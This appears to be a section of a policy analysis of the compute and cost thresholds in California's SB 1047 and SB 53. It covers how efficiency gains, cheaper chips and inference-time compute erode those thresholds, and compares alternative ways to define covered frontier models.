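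A company's newest flagship model is therefore not always its largest, and a fixed threshold can miss the better model if its training total falls below the cutoff. Suppose a developer trains one model with 3×10^26 operations and a better one with 1.5×10^26. Both pass the compute test. If the better one had taken 8×10^25, the bill would have covered only the weaker model.

The cost test fails sooner than the compute test. On the hypothetical newer chip used earlier, which performs 10^26 operations for $41 million, the better model's training run of 1.5×10^26 operations would cost about $62 million. That model would meet the compute test but not the cost test, so it would not be covered. The larger, weaker model would cost $123 million and stay covered.

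GPT-5 also weakens the case for one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They advised regulators to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 per cent in any case they knew of. That was a fair description of 2024, but when a developer improves its models mainly by using more compute in post-training, counting only the main run misses the part that is growing. SB 53's rule works better here because it adds reinforcement learning and later modifications to the total.

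Training runs also grew less than many people expected. The Assembly committee had imagined models of 10^27 to 10^29 operations within five years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written while xAI was still building its Colossus 2 data centre, reported that xAI was the only company said by some to have finished a run of 10^27 operations. It called the claim dubious, because other estimates put the run closer to 10^26. Building a large enough data centre takes years, and spreading a run over several sites is less efficient. As long as the biggest runs stay near 10^26, a threshold at that number covers some leading models and not others, so how a developer counts its operations matters much more than it would if the leaders had moved to 10^27.

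### Doing more with less

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by compute is that reaching a given performance takes steadily less compute. Cheaper chips add to the threat. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

A calculation shows how differently the two trends affect SB 1047's tests. It starts from Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024, which they called rather optimistic. It assumes that a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years, ignoring inflation, and, as before, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every year. The table gives the largest model outside the bill in "2024 terms", meaning the operations a developer would have needed for the same performance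 with 2024 methods.

| Year | Largest run outside the compute test, in 2024 terms | Largest run costing $100 million or less | The same run in 2024 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 |
| 2026 | 4×10^26 | 2.8×10^26 | 1.1×10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.6×10^27 | 5.3×10^26 | 8.6×10^27 |

By 2028 the bill would leave out models 60 times as strong, in 2024 terms, as the strongest it left out in 2024. Better methods account for a factor of 16 and cheaper chips for a factor of nearly four. Better methods weaken the compute test and the cost test equally, while cheaper chips weaken only the cost test. The factor of 16 assumes that the compute needed to train a model of a given strength halves each year. If it fell to a third each year, better methods would contribute a factor of 81 over the four years.

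To keep the threshold equivalent to 10^26 operations in 2024, the state agency would have needed to lower it to about 6×10^24 operations by 2028. A training run of that size would then cost a little over $1 million, far below the fixed $100 million condition. Without that condition, the law would have covered almost any company that wanted to train a model, contradicting the fourth premise, that the rules burden few companies.

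No threshold can both stay at the same level of capability and keep covering only a few companies. More companies can reach a given level of capability each year, so a threshold that covers only a few will later exempt models as capable as those it once covered. Heim and Koessler listed reasons to raise a threshold and reasons to lower it, but did not settle which should prevail. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers narrow coverage and wants the definition to follow the small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional rules.

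Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a personal computer trail the leading models by so little that any new capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". Training such a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7×10^24 operations by the usual estimate, and cost about $4.4 million at Meta's speed and $2 per chip-hour. Both figures are far below SB 1047's thresholds.

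This weakens any claim that duties on the largest developers can contain a dangerous capability, though those duties can still give the state some warning. If the ability to help with a biological weapon appears first in a covered model, the developer must test for it, and the state has some months before the ability is widespread. Lawmakers have to decide whether months of warning justify the bill's burdens. If they want control for years, they need rules that also cover developers who gain the same capability later, and no test based on the scale of training will do that for long.

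### Compute spent when a model runs

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute on each one. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts from which the system picks the best. Hooker objected that training thresholds don't account for these techniques, and cited an estimate that they improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5×10^24 operations would perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^26. She also noted that a user can improve a model's performance without training by pasting in whole books, or sensitive biological data, if the model accepts very long inputs.

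The trend has strengthened since she wrote. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate compute at the time of use, no existing regime imposes a duty based on that compute. The study still treats training thresholds as a useful first screen, though one that does not govern what happens after training.

Arnold and Bernardo answered that larger models also gain from running-time compute. For any fixed amount of it, the model trained with more compute tends to do better. Heim and Koessler had expected the same, and thought these techniques would rarely let a model overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, the techniques change the ranking of models little, and the largest remain the ones to watch. But they raise the absolute ability of every model, so a threshold set by looking at models that don't use them is too high.

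Heim and Koessler suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. If concern begins at 10^26 operations, this margin puts the threshold at 10^25, the EU's figure. Running-time compute is therefore mainly a reason to lower the threshold. It weakens the case for a training-compute test only where a smaller model with a large running budget beats a larger one on the same task. The cost test also leaves out running costs, so a company that spent $60 million on training and $200 million on running the model would count only the $60 million.

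Adding the compute used to run a model would not fix this, because the total would then depend on how many people use the model. A model with 500 billion weights performs about 10^12 operations per token, so it reaches 10^26 operations after writing 100 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot that writes emails could pass that figure while a model that helped one person design a pathogen never came near it. The compute available for a single hard task would be a better measure, but the developer does not know it before training and the user may control it afterwards.

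SB 1047 dealt with some of this for covered models, whose safety protocols had to address post-training modifications, but it left a gap in how it decided which models to cover.

### Knowing before training

The third premise has held up best, because a company already has to estimate its compute to set its budget. Heim and Koessler added that the firm renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design.

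Hooker replied that lawmakers had not explained how to count training operations. Several of her examples concern the stages of training, which SB 1047 left unclear, and two concern the structure of modern systems. In a "mixture of experts", a model consists of many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each input. If training took 1.2×10^26 operations spread evenly over eight experts, and two of them answer any given question, counting only those two gives 3×10^25. Hooker recommended counting every expert, which is also the natural reading of "trained using". Her other example was a product made of several models working in sequence. Three models trained with 5×10^25 operations each would not be covered, however well they worked together, because the definition applied to each model separately.

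Heim and Koessler thought the details of counting compute were not critical while training compute grew fourfold every year. At that rate, a twofold disagreement equals six months of growth. Arnold and Bernardo likewise expected order-of-magnitude differences to settle most cases. Both arguments work well when training runs quickly move past the threshold, but less well when many fall close to it. A counting rule would fix this problem, which is no reason to prefer a measure that is harder to count.

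### Other places to draw the line

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compares thresholds based on the developer, cost, the model's performance and its impact. For each type, the group considered when a company can know whether it meets the threshold, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. The group classed training compute as a measure of cost and advised against using it alone, though it accepted compute as an easy first filter. It described SB 1047 as using the monetary cost of training, omitting the compute test that a model also had to meet.

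A capability test would directly measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws, and cheaper chips and better methods would not make it obsolete. But the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that developers can generally measure capabilities only after training, so a law that relied on them could govern a model's release but hardly its development. Under such a test, SB 1047's duties to protect the weights and to be able to shut down training would have applied too late. There is also no agreed set of tests. Heim and Koessler warned that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation without making the model less capable.

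Someone would also have to decide which models to test. Unless every model, even a student's, had to be evaluated for weapons capabilities, the law would need a first filter to pick out the models likely to have them. Training compute is the obvious candidate.

The similar-performance clause that Wiener dropped in June 2024 was a benchmark test based on the performance a developer could reasonably expect. This was meant to avoid the timing problem, but two honest companies could forecast the same model's performance differently.

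Hooker proposed resetting the threshold each year to a fixed percentile of the models released that year, ranked by an index that combined several properties. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but a developer could not know in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on its competitors' models. If 40 notable models came out in a year and the law covered the top tenth, a company training a model with 2×10^26 operations would need to know whether four others ranked higher. The rule would also cover the top tenth in a year when every model was harmless.

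Another possibility is to regulate the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to regulate the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, as American law does in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A company-level rule would cover both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, regardless of which took more compute. It would also cover risks that arise during research, before there is a finished model to measure.

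Newsom's working group was sceptical of the usual measures of company size. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may all be relatively small by head count, while a huge firm in another industry would qualify even if it were only trying out AI. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built influential models. SB 53 nonetheless uses revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties, but it also requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes huge firms that are only trying out AI.

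A test based on spending on AI research would suit the industry better than one based on revenue, because it would measure the activity the law is concerned with. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing power went to experiments, not to training runs or to serving customers. Little of that would have counted toward SB 1047's cost test. A company could spend $1 billion on experiments and $80 million on the final training run, and have no covered model. A spending test would need a definition of AI research that accountants can apply, because a car maker developing self-driving software might spend as much as a laboratory training language models.

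The number of users is a natural measure for harms that grow with a model's popularity, but a bad one for weapons, where a single user is enough to cause the harm. Nobody knows how many people run a model after downloading it, either.

| Test | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Largely, through chip providers | Better methods and running-time compute |
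| Training cost at market prices | Roughly | Poorly | Also weakens as chips get cheaper |
| Capability evaluation | No | Yes, with access to the model | No agreed tests |
| Expected benchmark equivalence | Only as a forecast | After training | Honest developers can disagree |
| Percentile of the year's models | No | Yes, if developers publish the data | Covers the top group even if it is harmless |
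| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Misses rich start-ups with few sales |
| AI research spending | Yes | With audited accounts | Needs a definition of AI research |
| Number of users | No | Not for downloaded models | Irrelevant to misuse by one person |

The working group cited an earlier New York law on AI to show why outside checks matter. Firms judged for themselves where they stood under that law, and few did anything that outsiders could see, a result researchers called "null compliance." SB 1047's cost test risked the same outcome because developers "reasonably assessed" the cost themselves.

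### Combining tests and leaving room to change them

Most people on both sides of the argument recommended combining compute with other measures. Hooker wanted compute to be one measure among several, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, more mildly recommended complementary measures and a clear way of counting operations. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as the filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Arnold and Bernardo recommended the same pairing. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except for inflation. A state agency was to reset the compute figures every year from 2027.

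How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. Requiring a model to meet two tests protects small developers, while accepting either one catches more dangerous models. SB 1047 required a model to meet both a compute test and a cost test. Both measures grow with the size of the training run, so the cost test added little information about risk. Pairing the compute test with a capability test would have added much more.

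A legal definition that relies on a single measure can become outdated, as American export controls on supercomputers did. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Newsom's working group recommended that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure as well as the threshold, but SB 1047 let its agency change only the threshold.

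Heim and Koessler accepted that compute alone can trigger some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, as long as a developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Arnold and Bernardo suggested a similar exemption for a model that has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. The EU AI Act has a similar provision. The Assembly removed SB 1047's version, the limited duty exemption, which had required developers to show too early that precautions were unnecessary. Under the amended bill, the developer of a harmless covered model had to pay for an audit every year until the agency raised the threshold for everyone.
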